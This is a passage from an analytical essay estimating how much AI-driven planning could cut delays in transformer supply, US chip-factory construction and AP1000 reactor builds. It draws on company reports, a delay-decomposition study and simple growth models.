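The redesign in the last row assumes that engineers spend three months changing the drawings and that smaller transformers take 20 months to arrive. xAI did something similar in Memphis when it used turbines on trailers instead of waiting for a full grid connection. Areva considered changing its EPR so it could make the largest vessel part from a 350-ton ingot instead of one weighing more than 500 tons. It could then have cast the ingot itself after investing about $155 million. Reactor builders can also weld two smaller forgings together, as American and French companies did for decades, but inspectors then have to check the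 extra welds throughout the plant's life.

### What if every buyer plans well?

Ordering ten months early is a planning decision, and an AI planner could make it for every component on the list. It could also search for available substitutes and redesign the plant to use them. For a single owner, this might eliminate the whole 16-month delay.

If every buyer ordered ten months before approval, the factory would receive ten months of extra orders at once. The queue would grow from 280 orders to 380, or from 28 months to 38. The total wait would rise to 50 months, so each buyer would still receive a transformer 40 months after approval. If only some buyers ordered early, they would gain time by delaying the others.

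Substitutes can become scarce too. If everyone switches to smaller transformers, the wait for those will also grow, unless the factories that make them have spare capacity. Power Magazine reported that some brokers think there is plenty, and that they blame the transformer shortage on buyers looking at too few suppliers. If they are right, an AI that searched for suppliers worldwide could help every buyer at once. But brokers make money by finding unfamiliar suppliers, and data-centre companies have so much at stake that they probably haven't overlooked many idle factories. Some of those factories may be waiting for a utility to test and approve their products.

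Better planning could still shorten the wait for everyone. If AI scheduling raised the factory's output from 10 transformers a month to 11, the 28-month queue would shrink to about 25 months without a new building. That depends on whether the factory loses time to poor scheduling or already runs its slowest machine around the clock.

Buyers could also trade places in the queue. A transformer might sit in storage at a late project while a finished data centre waits for one, and swapping the two deliveries would save time without any new manufacturing capacity. The main obstacle is that manufacturers design large transformers for particular projects, as Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* notes. AI could help engineers agree on a few standard designs, though it might also make custom designs so easy that nobody bothers to standardise. The buyers would still have to agree on a price for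 the swap.

Earlier orders might lead manufacturers to build new factories sooner, if they believed the buyers would follow through. With abundant AI planning, a developer could easily prepare plans for ten sites and reserve turbines for all of them while intending to build only two. A manufacturer that remembered UniStar would take such reservations less seriously or ask for more money up front. SoftBank had already paid more than half the price of nearly 8 GW of equipment for one site in Ohio, but GE Vernova didn't expect shipments to increase much until 2028 and 2029.

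AI could also design the new factory and order its machines, but GE Vernova's newly installed machines typically take six to twelve months to reach their planned output. The factory's owners also still have to bet that customers will keep ordering after the current backlog is filled.

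## Why were new chip factories in Arizona, Ohio and Texas late?

Building a factory is the same gamble for chipmakers as for turbine makers, but with more money at stake. In 2020, the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced a factory in Arizona. Samsung followed in Taylor, Texas, and Intel in Ohio. All three companies later announced delays, but these delays are weak evidence that Western countries build slowly. TSMC's first factory still opened about when the company had originally promised, and Intel and Samsung slowed down largely because they lacked customers.

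### What a chip factory needs

Machines build chips in layers on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so the wafers stay in a cleanroom, where fans constantly push air through fine filters. Between steps, machines rinse the wafers with ultrapure water, which a treatment plant makes by removing almost all minerals and particles. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites estimates that a modern factory uses about five million gallons of water a day. It may also use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes.

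Crews also have to install leak-tight pipes for dozens of gases and chemicals, some of them toxic. Vibration from a motorway or railway can disturb the machines, so owners look for quiet sites.

The machines, which the industry calls tools, usually cost more than the building. VerWey puts the building at 20 to 40 percent of the capital cost. The most advanced tools print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and each one arrives in 40 freight containers. After installers connect a tool, engineers qualify it by running test wafers and adjusting it until the results meet the specification. They then have to get hundreds of manufacturing steps working together, so a factory whose building is finished can still be more than a year from selling chips.

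### Promises and results

Most of the dates below come from company announcements collected in the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The last column shows the status in late 2026.

| Factory | First target for production | Revised target | Actual or expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | 2024 | 2025 (July 2023) | late 2024 |
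| TSMC Arizona, second | 2026 (Dec 2022) | at least a year later (Jan 2024) | second half of 2027 |
| Intel Ohio, first | 2025 (Jan 2022) | after late 2026 (Feb 2024) | 2030 or 2031 |
| Samsung Taylor | second half of 2024 (Nov 2021) | 2025 (Dec 2023), then late 2026 | 2027 |

### TSMC: too few installers

TSMC started construction in April 2021. In July 2023, its chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that the company couldn't find enough skilled workers to install its tools, according to the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023). He expected production to slip to 2025. Fortune (2023) reported that the original target had been late 2024.

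TSMC wanted to send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers, but the council representing many of the site's construction unions objected. The two sides settled in December 2023. TSMC reportedly agreed to support a training programme, and the council accepted that some specialists would come from abroad.

The factory entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024, according to a copy of a later TSMC investor call on the industry website SemiWiki. That was earlier than the revised date and roughly on time by the original one, but construction and installation were still slow, taking about three and a half years.

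Unfamiliar permits and building codes probably caused some of that delay. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), which relays a Taiwanese newspaper's report, credits TSMC's later progress to experience with American suppliers, regulation and project management, but doesn't say how much delay each had caused. Permits don't seem to have held up the later buildings for long. In January 2026, TSMC was applying for a permit to build a fourth factory (The Tribune, *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*), and by July it was preparing the site (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

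The second factory was late partly for a different reason. When TSMC postponed it in January 2024, the company cited uncertainty about federal money. The CHIPS Act had set aside $39 billion for chip factories in August 2022, but the government didn't announce its first final award until September 2024.

It is unclear whether TSMC's later Arizona factories are going up faster. Hartware reports that the company has cut construction time overseas from about six quarters to four or five, while the first Arizona factory took up to three years. But TSMC had started building its third Arizona factory by January 2026 and doesn't plan to move tools in until September 2027, at least 20 months, or nearly seven quarters, after construction began.

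### Intel: too few customers

Intel announced its Ohio site in January 2022 and broke ground later that year. In February 2024, it gave up on starting production in 2025 and expected to finish construction in late 2026. WVXU's *Intel announces delay to opening of New Albany plant* (2024) reports that the company said it hadn't changed its pace and that such factories typically take three to five years from groundbreaking. Three years from late 2022 is late 2025, so the original schedule left no room for delays, and the first postponement mostly corrected an unrealistic date.

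In May 2024, Intel still said construction of its Ohio factory was on schedule (Journal-News, *‘Silicon Heartland’ construction on schedule at Intel semiconductor plants to employ 3,000*). Nine months later, it moved completion to 2030. Intel was short of money, its chief executive had left in December 2024, and it needed outside customers to fill the factory. It said it would build more slowly but could speed up "if customer demand warrants" (ABC News, *Intel again pushes back expected opening for semiconductor plant in central Ohio*). The next chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, slowed the work further and said Intel had invested too much too soon (WVXU, *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab*, 2026).

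A chipmaker can save a lot of money by waiting if it hasn't yet bought the tools, which are the largest expense, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel delays $100 billion Ohio chipmaking site to next decade*. If a company installs $10 billion of tools that will be worth nothing after five years, each year without orders wastes $2 billion. An unfinished building loses value much more slowly. By the end of 2025, Intel had spent a little over $5 billion on an Ohio project expected to cost $28 billion.

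In October 2026, Intel installed the first large truss at its Ohio site and kept its target of 2030 or 2031, according to Asianet Newsable's *Intel’s $28B Ohio Chip Project Hits Construction Milestone After Years Of Delays*. UA.News' *Intel installs first large load-bearing truss at Ohio factory* reported that Intel had still not announced a major outside customer for Ohio. Intel was also installing tools at another new factory in Arizona and expected to open it by the end of 2028.

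### Samsung: too few customers and too many faulty chips

Samsung's first postponement, in December 2023, may also have been linked to federal money, since industry media reported that the company was pressing the government to pay out faster. Construction then stalled through 2024 and into 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*, reports attributed the stall to a lack of committed customers and low yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work).

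Low yield and a lack of customers make each other worse. Suppose a wafer costs $16,000 to process and holds 200 chips. Each working chip costs $160 at a yield of 50 percent and $100 at 80 percent. Customers therefore prefer manufacturers with higher yields, but engineers raise yield partly by processing wafers for customers.

Samsung also changed its plan for the Taylor factory from 4-nanometre chips to 2-nanometre chips, a newer generation of the technology. The switch contributed to the latest delay, according to Tech Times' *Samsung Taylor Fab Production Confirmed for 2027* (2026). In September 2025, analysts estimated that about 50 percent of the chips made with Samsung's first 2-nanometre process worked, while commercial production usually required at least 60 percent.

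In July 2025, Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips from Samsung's Taylor plant. Samsung held a ceremony to mark the tools' arrival nine months later, and in May 2026 one of its vice presidents said production for customers would begin in 2027. In September, CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026), a Russian report based on the trade paper DigiTimes, said the schedule had been moved up further, with trial production by early October. But in November, Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) put the start in December, so the reported two-month gain seems to have disappeared.

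Low yield could still cause problems. CNews reported a recent yield of around 80 percent, but Tom's Hardware had reported about 55 percent only a month earlier. Both figures come from outside Samsung. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, argued that yield and output at Taylor would determine whether Samsung could build on its new orders.

### Delay by choice

If Intel opens its first Ohio factory in 2030, the project will have taken about twice as long as planned, a worse schedule overrun than the average nuclear plant's. Most of that delay came about because Intel slowed construction when nobody had ordered the factory's output, so it isn't evidence of how fast people can build a chip factory.

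A company may prefer to blame the market for its own construction problems, so one check is whether work sped up after orders arrived. At Taylor, it did so within a year of the Tesla contract. Intel's claim about its Ohio site remains untested because no customer has yet placed a large order there.

A factory can also lack customers for technical reasons. In 2026, TSMC couldn't make enough advanced chips to meet demand, yet Intel still lacked a major outside customer for its Ohio site. Buyers want a manufacturer with a proven process, and a new building doesn't provide that.

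### Do American chip factories take longer to build?

VerWey compared 635 chip factories built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The worldwide average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days, a little under two years.

| Region | Average days, 1990–2020 | Average days, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | – |
| South Korea | 620 | – |
| Taiwan | 654 | 642 |
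| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | – |
| China | 701 | 675 |
| Americas | 736 | 918 (United States only) |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | – |

Over the whole period, factories in the Americas took only about 12 weeks longer to build than those in Taiwan, but in the 2010s American factories took 276 days longer. The American average in the 1990s was 665 days.

VerWey attributes part of the American delay to permits. Large federal environmental reviews took an average of 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, and clean-air permits can take 12 to 18 months. But he measures from the start of construction, so permits that owners need before then can't explain the gap in his data. His measure would exclude, for example, the wait to start building Micron's planned factory in New York. The company wanted to start construction in 2024, but the environmental review ran late, Tom's Hardware reported, and work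 didn't begin until January 2026.

Permits and inspections during construction could still explain some of the gap. However, most of the main federal environmental laws date from the 1960s and 1970s, so they alone don't explain why American factories took longer to build in the 2010s than in the 1990s. Lack of practice may be a better explanation, as it was for reactors. The United States started and finished 22 factories on new sites in the 2010s, down from 55 in the 1990s, while China built 95.

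The American average could also include delays that companies chose. Intel's Ohio factory will take about 3,000 days from groundbreaking if it opens at the end of 2030. If one of the 22 factories had taken that long, it would have raised the average by about 100 days, more than a third of the gap with Taiwan. VerWey's figures also leave out expansions of existing factories.

Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the chip-factory builder Exyte, said factories take about 38 months in America and about 34 in Europe, compared with roughly 20 for a recent one in Taiwan, according to TechSpot. This comparison exaggerates the difference in building speed, because the American figure includes permits and design, while TrendForce (2025) describes the Taiwanese figure as construction time. Blaschitz attributes Taiwan's lead mainly to experience.

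### How much did the rush of orders in 2026 help?

TSMC brought production at its second Arizona factory forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner. In July 2026, it raised its planned spending in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion. It said in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it foresaw no bottlenecks because it arranges tools with its suppliers well in advance. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reported that the company broke ground on a fifth factory on 4 December but gave no production date.

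Strong demand therefore brought the second factory forward by up to a year. But TSMC had finished the building by January 2026, and even the accelerated plan has volume production starting at least 18 months later. Workers have to fit out the cleanroom, and tools weren't due to arrive until the last quarter of 2026. Some of that wait may be left over from the slower schedule, because TSMC couldn't immediately reschedule every tool delivery.

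Mass production at Samsung's Taylor factory will start at least 17 months after the Tesla contract, even though construction began in 2022. Both cases fit MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption that a high-tech factory takes one to three years, at least for companies with money, customers and a site. Neither case suggests that orders alone can shorten this to a few months.

TSMC can produce some extra chips sooner without a new building. In Taiwan, it is converting tools from its 5-nanometre process to make 3-nanometre chips and trying to get more wafers from its existing factories.

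### What could better planning have changed?

TSMC had more than two years between starting construction in Arizona and announcing the shortage of installers. In 2021, a good planner could have estimated how many installers would be needed in 2023 and started training and union talks. That might have saved months, but new installers would still have needed practice. AI could also have checked designs against American building codes before construction and helped officials process applications for federal money. The government would still have had to decide which companies to pay and on what terms.

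Better planning would probably not have opened Intel's Ohio factory sooner. If Intel had correctly forecast in 2022 that it would lack customers, it might have started building later and spent its $5 billion later.

AI could help more with Samsung's yield, because it could search measurements from thousands of wafers for the cause of a defect. But an advanced wafer takes months to process. Suppose each round of changes takes three months to test, and engineers need six rounds to reach an acceptable yield. If AI chose the changes well enough to need only three rounds, the work would still take nine months instead of eighteen. Engineers can test several changes at once, but some problems appear only after they have fixed others.

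TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that developing a new process, building the capacity and increasing production takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". He has a reason to stress the difficulty, since doing so discourages competitors. His figure also includes research that a company doesn't have to repeat when it uses an existing process in a new factory. To expand sooner, a chipmaker could build more factories for its current process while AI helps develop the next one, as long as customers keep buying the older chips.

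## How much of the delay would abundant AI planning remove?

TSMC sped up its second Arizona factory because customers wanted chips sooner. Companies that want to build reactors hope to save time by having AI plan the work, but they have tried this mainly in desk work and simulations. Any estimate of the months saved therefore has to combine those limited results with what we know about the causes of delay.

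### One room of an AP1000

In November 2025, Westinghouse and Google demonstrated a planning tool for the AP1000 that their engineers had built in about six weeks. Nuclear News' *Can AI deliver nuclear on time and on budget?* (2025) describes a demonstration on a single room.

1. The software reads the room's 3D design and breaks the work into 345 tasks, such as fitting pipes and welding steel.
2. It simulates likely disruptions, such as late deliveries or a shortage of nuclear electricians, and predicts that the room will take about 160 days.
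3. Before each day's work, it identifies the blocked tasks and looks for the available ones that would do most to reduce the total cost and duration.
4. A person reviews the new schedule and approves it.

After the software rearranged the schedule over ten rounds, the estimated cost of the room fell 26 percent, from $3.8 million to about $2.8 million. This is the companies' own claim about a simulation, and nobody has tested it by building the room under both schedules. The saving is also measured against the schedule the software started with. A good human scheduler would have moved crews away from blocked tasks too, so the gain over ordinary competent planning is probably smaller.

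Building a whole AP1000 reactor involves hundreds of thousands of tasks. Crews in different rooms compete for the same cranes and electricians, which makes the full problem much harder but also gives a good planner more to improve. Finishing one room sooner brings the opening date forward only if that room is on the critical path.

Earlier that year, the two companies had used AI to generate work packages for AP1000 modules, according to Google Cloud's *Westinghouse to Accelerate U.S. Nuclear Reactor Construction and Enhance Operations* (2025). Vogtle's crews were often short of such packages, so generating them with AI could be valuable. Google's *How Westinghouse is reenergizing nuclear power with — and for — AI* claims "significant time and cost savings" from early pilots but gives no figures.

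### Other trials

Bechtel, which managed construction at Vogtle after Westinghouse's bankruptcy, has built an AI agent to review design changes. The agent checks how far the work has progressed and what materials the company has already bought, then helps managers see how a change would affect the project. A Bechtel manager told ASCE, the American civil engineers' society, that another agent divides a design into work packages in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. These are also a company's claims about its own tools, and they concern planning time, not construction time.

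The software company Palantir and an American start-up, The Nuclear Company, are developing a "Nuclear Operating System". They say it will track parts, warn of shortages and give crews instructions that reflect conditions on site, according to World Nuclear News' *Companies partner on AI platform to speed up nuclear deployments*. So far these are promises, and The Nuclear Company (2026) doesn't plan to start construction until 2028 at its proposed Kentucky site, which would have up to six AP1000 reactors.

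Independent tests suggest that AI can already do some of the engineering. *Buildrix* (2026) gave AI agents eight building-engineering tasks, such as modelling a heat pump. The agents scored 78 on average and the engineers 84. An average run took about nine minutes and cost 58 cents. The agents matched or beat the engineer on three tasks, although the engineer had scored poorly on two of those. We can't conclude much about a power station from eight tasks, but the low price makes nearly unlimited expert analysis easier to imagine.

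*AI in Construction Management* (2026), a case study with the contractor NCC, tested forecasts on a real power line. It reports that a model combining random simulations with a neural network explained 92 percent of the variation in the results it was predicting. That figure measures forecasting accuracy, and more accurate forecasts do not necessarily reduce delays.

In 2026, the closest things to a comparison group came from two companies that sell construction software. PlanRadar surveyed 1,728 professionals and found that managers who didn't use AI to handle mid-project changes reported more delays and disputes than those who did, according to Construction Management, a trade magazine. SmartPM claimed that organisations using advanced schedule analysis cut delays by as much as 60 percent, ForConstructionPros reported. Neither result shows that the software caused the difference. A firm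 that buys scheduling software may also have better managers, and "as much as" describes the best result rather than a typical one.

In SmartPM's report, only 24 percent of general contractors said their schedules accurately reflected conditions on site. An AI planner working from the other schedules would rearrange tasks based on inaccurate information.

### Where 26 months went

To estimate how many months AI planning could save, we need a project whose delay somebody has divided by cause. Forsyth and colleagues provide one in an August 2026 paper that compares two models of an American reactor opening in 1987, both drawn from a government cost database. The model representing the better-run plants of the time takes 72 months to build, while the one representing typical experience takes 98 months and costs $1.31 billion more in 1987 dollars, including interest.

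The researchers then estimate how much of the extra cost and time came from each cause. The last column converts each cause's estimated share of the delay into months.

| Cause | Share of extra cost | Share of delay | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rework | 47.7% | 31.7% | 8.2 |
| Low productivity | 30.1% | 32.2% | 8.4 |
| Financing | 18.2% | – | – |
| Supply delays | 4.0% | 36.1% | 9.4 |

Late parts account for only 4 percent of the extra cost but more than a third of the delay. Waiting for a pump costs much less than tearing out a wall, but it can delay the opening just as long. Applying the cost shares to the 26-month delay would attribute about one month to late parts instead of nine.

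### How much of this is assumed?

These figures look more precise than they are. Neither plant is real, and the researchers call their analysis a stylised exercise.

They assumed crews at the typical plant were 75 percent as productive as those at the better one. That number comes from Vogtle in 2020 and 2021, where work took 1.3 to 1.4 times the planned hours, so they were applying a recent project's productivity to a plant from the 1980s. They then chose the amount of rework that would make the total cost come out right. Not all of the parts match, however. The modeled cost of factory equipment is 29 percent above the database's figure.

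They turned productivity and rework into time with the formula for labour hours used earlier:

72 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 1.327 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 88.6 months

Here 1.327 is the rework factor, which means rework adds about a third to the work. The formula accounts for 16.6 months of the delay. The researchers attributed the other 9.4 months to suppliers because the model had no other remaining cause. The model leaves out strikes, lawsuits and political delays, so it would also count any such delays as late parts. If the formula's weights were 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, rework and low productivity would account for about 22 months and suppliers for fewer than 4.

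Other results depend on similar assumptions. The researchers assumed 4 percent interest, which they acknowledge is very low for the 1980s. At 8 percent, financing would make up about 31 percent of the extra cost. When they lowered the assumed skill of the construction companies from medium-high to medium, the share of the extra cost attributed to those companies rose from 26 to 38 percent.

Assigning months of delay to each cause still helps show how an estimate works, and the three causes resemble the main problems at Vogtle and Flamanville. But a one-month difference between causes does not count as a finding.

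### Adding up the months

The calculation itself is simple:

months saved = sum of (months lost to each cause × fraction that AI removes)

Nobody has measured the fractions, so the ones below are rough judgements based on the cases in earlier sections.

| | Months lost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low productivity | 8.4 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Rework | 8.2 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Supply delays | 9.4 | 0% | 25% | 75% |
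| **Months saved** | | **3.3** | **9.8** | **20.3** |
| **Construction time** | **98** | **95** | **88** | **78** |

In the low case, managers treat the AI's schedule much as Southern Nuclear treated its monitors' warnings. Every buyer also orders parts early, so the queue gets longer and no one moves up in it.

In the middle case, managers mostly follow the plan. Surveys of nuclear craft workers suggest that about two thirds of the hours they lost to causes other than rework came from problems a planner could mostly fix, such as missing tools and materials. AI planning removes three fifths of those fixable hours, or 40 percent of all hours lost to causes other than rework. It also prevents half the rework by finishing drawings before construction, but it can't prevent bad welds. It cuts the supply delay by a quarter by ordering earlier and finding substitutes.

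The high case requires almost everything to go well: designers freeze the design, regulators leave the rules unchanged, and factories have enough spare capacity to respond to earlier orders. AI planning would be only partly responsible for that.

The middle case seems the most reasonable of the three, and it shortens construction by 10 percent. The sum is approximate because slow crews also do rework slowly. In the model, removing all the rework first saves about nine months, and then removing the low productivity saves about seven. If the low productivity is removed first, that saves about nine months and removing the rework saves about seven. The calculation also ignores any overlap between the three delays, which could make the saving smaller.

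Projects with longer delays have more to gain from AI planning. Vogtle Unit 3 took 124 months from first concrete to commercial operation, 52 months longer than the better plant in the model. If AI removed the same share of that excess as in the middle case, it would save about 20 months, worth about $2 billion at Vogtle's cost of delay.

Even if AI removed all 26 extra months, the plant in the model would still take 72. Better planning could save some of those 72 months too, since the better-run plants of the 1980s surely had some waste, and China plans to build its CAP1000s in about 56 months. But going far below what the best builders achieve would take new designs, construction methods or machines. Even with perfect sequencing, crews would still have to lay down thick welds and heat up and test systems.

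### Amdahl's law

The pump house showed that making design ten times faster shortened the project by only 15 percent. Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

In the pump house, design took 10 of the 60 days, so p was one sixth. Making design 10 times as fast (s = 10) made the whole project 1.18 times as fast, and instant design would have made it only 1.2 times as fast. If all 26 extra months at the typical 1987 plant disappeared, p would be 26 ÷ 98 and construction would be 1.36 times as fast.

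Forsyth and colleagues' formula for construction time has the same form, with p equal to 0.3. If crews needed almost no labour hours at all, the 72-month plant would still take 50 months. (The formula may not hold for so little labour.)

The result depends heavily on whether we count the time spent planning before construction. Forsyth and colleagues cite reports recommending that nuclear projects spend as much as half of their timeline on this planning. Suppose a project spends six years on planning and six on construction. If AI made all of the planning ten times faster, the total would fall from 12 years to 6.6, a much bigger saving than any in the table above.

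But some of those first six years aren't spent thinking. In WPXI's *Westinghouse exec talks nuclear development, navigating new energy ecosystem* (2026), Westinghouse's chief technology officer, Lou Martinez Sancho, said that it takes time to agree contracts, build the supply chain and align the utilities. If such things took three of the six years and AI couldn't speed them up, the project would take 9.3 years. Faster negotiations could then shorten the project more than better AI would.

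Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same. A programmer who can't speed up a slow step sometimes finds a way to do without it, and an engineer might too.

### The case for fast industrial growth

People who expect an industrial explosion can accept that AI won't build an AP1000 reactor in a year. They expect growth to start with AI directing human workers. AI would tell each person what to do next and correct mistakes as they happened, making average workers nearly as productive as the best. It would run factories as well as the best managers, and people who lost office jobs would move into physical work. Some of them think these changes together could raise physical output about tenfold.

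The craft workers' survey makes part of this plausible. If workers on nuclear sites lost most of their week to waiting and rework, better coordination alone could raise their output a lot. A tenfold rise seems much less likely on a building site, where crews share cranes and wait for parts, but plenty of work elsewhere has fewer such limits.

In the next stage, robots would do the physical work and build more robots. Human labour would then stop limiting growth, which would depend mainly on how quickly machines and factories could make more of themselves. Each year, American manufacturers produce value equal to roughly half the value of their buildings and equipment. If they could put all of it into new factories that opened immediately, their capacity would double in about 1.4 years.

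New factories don't open at once, though. Suppose each one starts producing only after a fixed construction time. Growth then follows this equation:

growth rate = 0.5 × e^(−growth rate × construction time)

The second part makes growth slower because the factories opening today were paid for when the economy was smaller. The solutions look like this:

| Construction time | Time for capacity to double |
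|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years |
| 12 months | 2.0 years |
| 36 months | 2.9 years |
| 72 months | 4.0 years |
| 88 months | 4.4 years |
| 98 months | 4.7 years |

If everything took as long to build as a reactor, the middle case of AI planning would shorten the doubling time only slightly, from 4.7 years to 4.4. Even doubling every 4.7 years would be far faster than economies grow today. Most of the speed in this example comes from using all output to expand, with robots supplying the labour, so long construction times would slow growth but not stop it.

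Even if factories could be built instantly, doubling would take 1.4 years in this example. Doubling in a few months would require machines that produce much more for their cost.

Sceptics can accept that AI will be clever and still make a strong case that an economy can grow only as fast as the inputs it can't do without. If robots can build a factory in two months but the transformer takes three years, the factory can't run until the transformer arrives, and expanding transformer production runs into other shortages. Each improvement may also require experiments that can't be sped up, such as those that depend on a wafer spending months in a chip factory. And people would still control land, permits and safety rules, and might not want their surroundings rebuilt every few years.

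In past shortages, producers have often found substitutes for scarce inputs, so one missing part need not hold up an economy forever. But new capacity can take years to build, as it did for reactor forgings, and substitution can also be too slow for an economy that is supposed to double every few months.

### Could AI design around the slow steps?

Because large electrical transformers take three years to obtain, an AI might design a factory that doesn't need one. With enough design work, it could do the same for every slow part and choose products that robots can make quickly from common materials. This possibility is the best reply to the argument from megaprojects. An industrial explosion wouldn't need nuclear power stations if something easier to build could supply the electricity.

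At least one study has tried to work this out in detail. According to Epoch AI, Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and calculated that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. Solar power is a sensible place to start because it has the smallest overruns in Flyvbjerg's table. But nobody has built Binder's system, and abundant robot labour is a much bigger assumption than abundant planning.

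Epoch AI wants more people to forecast how long AIs would take to develop other technologies, by defining each technology precisely, stating what the AI can do and how many copies there are, and then estimating the development time. In defence of such forecasts, it points to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who correctly calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Few people worked on rockets for much of that time, and a large population of AIs could have done the design work sooner, but they would still have needed engine tests to find out which designs exploded.

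The main objection to redesign is that a new design is the first of its kind, so its builders give up what earlier builders learned. Westinghouse says the AP1000's design is finished, with more than 90,000 drawings and diagrams and approval in four countries (Interfax-Ukraine, *Westinghouse already has full documentation package for AP1000 construction*). It has also processed about half of the lessons from the American and Chinese projects. Even so, the company expects to need until 2028 just to adapt the documents for Europe.

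Suppose an AI designs a new reactor that experienced crews could build in 48 months instead of 72. Testing and approval take 24 months, and the first unit takes 72 months to build because no crew has built one before.

| | AP1000 opens | New design opens |
|---|---|---|
| First plant | month 72 | month 96 |
| Second plant | month 144 | month 144 |
| Third plant | month 216 | month 192 |

If builders start each plant when the previous one is finished, the new design is no faster until the third plant, 16 years after the start. An owner who needs electricity soon should probably choose the old design.

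The objection is much weaker for small things that are quick to build. If a new solar unit takes two months to make, its builders can complete ten rounds of improvement in under two years, whereas ten rounds of 72-month reactors would take 60 years. AI could also run many versions side by side, and a failed solar unit does little harm. So if AI redesign leads to fast growth, it will probably be through products that people can test cheaply and build often. Industries that need large forgings, deep tunnels or long safety trials would grow more slowly.

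### Would AI decide anything?

In the Westinghouse demonstration, a person had to approve the schedule. That is sensible for a nuclear plant, but that person may have reasons to ignore the AI's advice. The software also optimises for whatever goal its owner sets. If Southern Nuclear had asked an AI for the fastest way to reach the next testing milestone, the AI might have recommended the same shortcuts that the managers took.

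AI might improve some incentives by making it easier to establish who caused a delay. Forsyth and colleagues calculate that, under fixed-price contracts for their typical plant, construction companies would lose $61 million in profit because of other people's mistakes, and equipment suppliers would lose $22 million. Companies in that position tend to sue. At Vogtle, contractors billed the owners an extra $58 million for excavation and blamed incorrect information about the site. The owners paid half, and the contractors went to court over the rest.

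With a reliable record of every late drawing and delivery, an owner could pay each company for its own performance. The contract could offer a bonus for getting the roof on within seven days of other crews finishing the walls and lifting in the equipment, rather than by a fixed date such as 12 August. AI could keep such records for thousands of tasks. But the companies would have to agree to share their data, and each could use its own AI to argue that a delay was somebody else's fault.

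Reducing a delay sometimes requires the person in charge to give something up. During the construction of Heathrow's Terminal 5, a steel contractor working for a fixed price was losing time because the concrete was late. The airport's owner agreed to pay the steel contractor's actual costs, plus a profit for meeting milestones. The concrete contractor then added workers, and the steel contractor rearranged its work to fit. An AI could have suggested this arrangement, but only the owner could accept the extra financial risk.

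Approvals are similar. In PlanRadar's survey, nearly three quarters of respondents said approvals for changes often came late, and a quarter estimated that this typically added a month. Bechtel's agent may show a manager the effects of a change sooner, but the client still has to approve it. Clients could let an AI approve small changes by itself, perhaps those costing less than $10,000, much as the software company in an earlier section let AI review more of its code. That would give AI some real authority, but only because a client had delegated it and accepted responsibility for the mistakes.

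Some of the largest time savings may come from spending money early. In June 2026, the US Department of Energy conditionally committed $17.5 billion to finance long-lead components for up to ten AP1000 reactors. Westinghouse, which would sell the reactors, expects that buying these parts in advance could shorten projects by up to three years. That is more than all the excess time at the typical 1987 plant. AI could work out which parts to order and when, but the government would still have to risk paying for reactors that nobody finishes.
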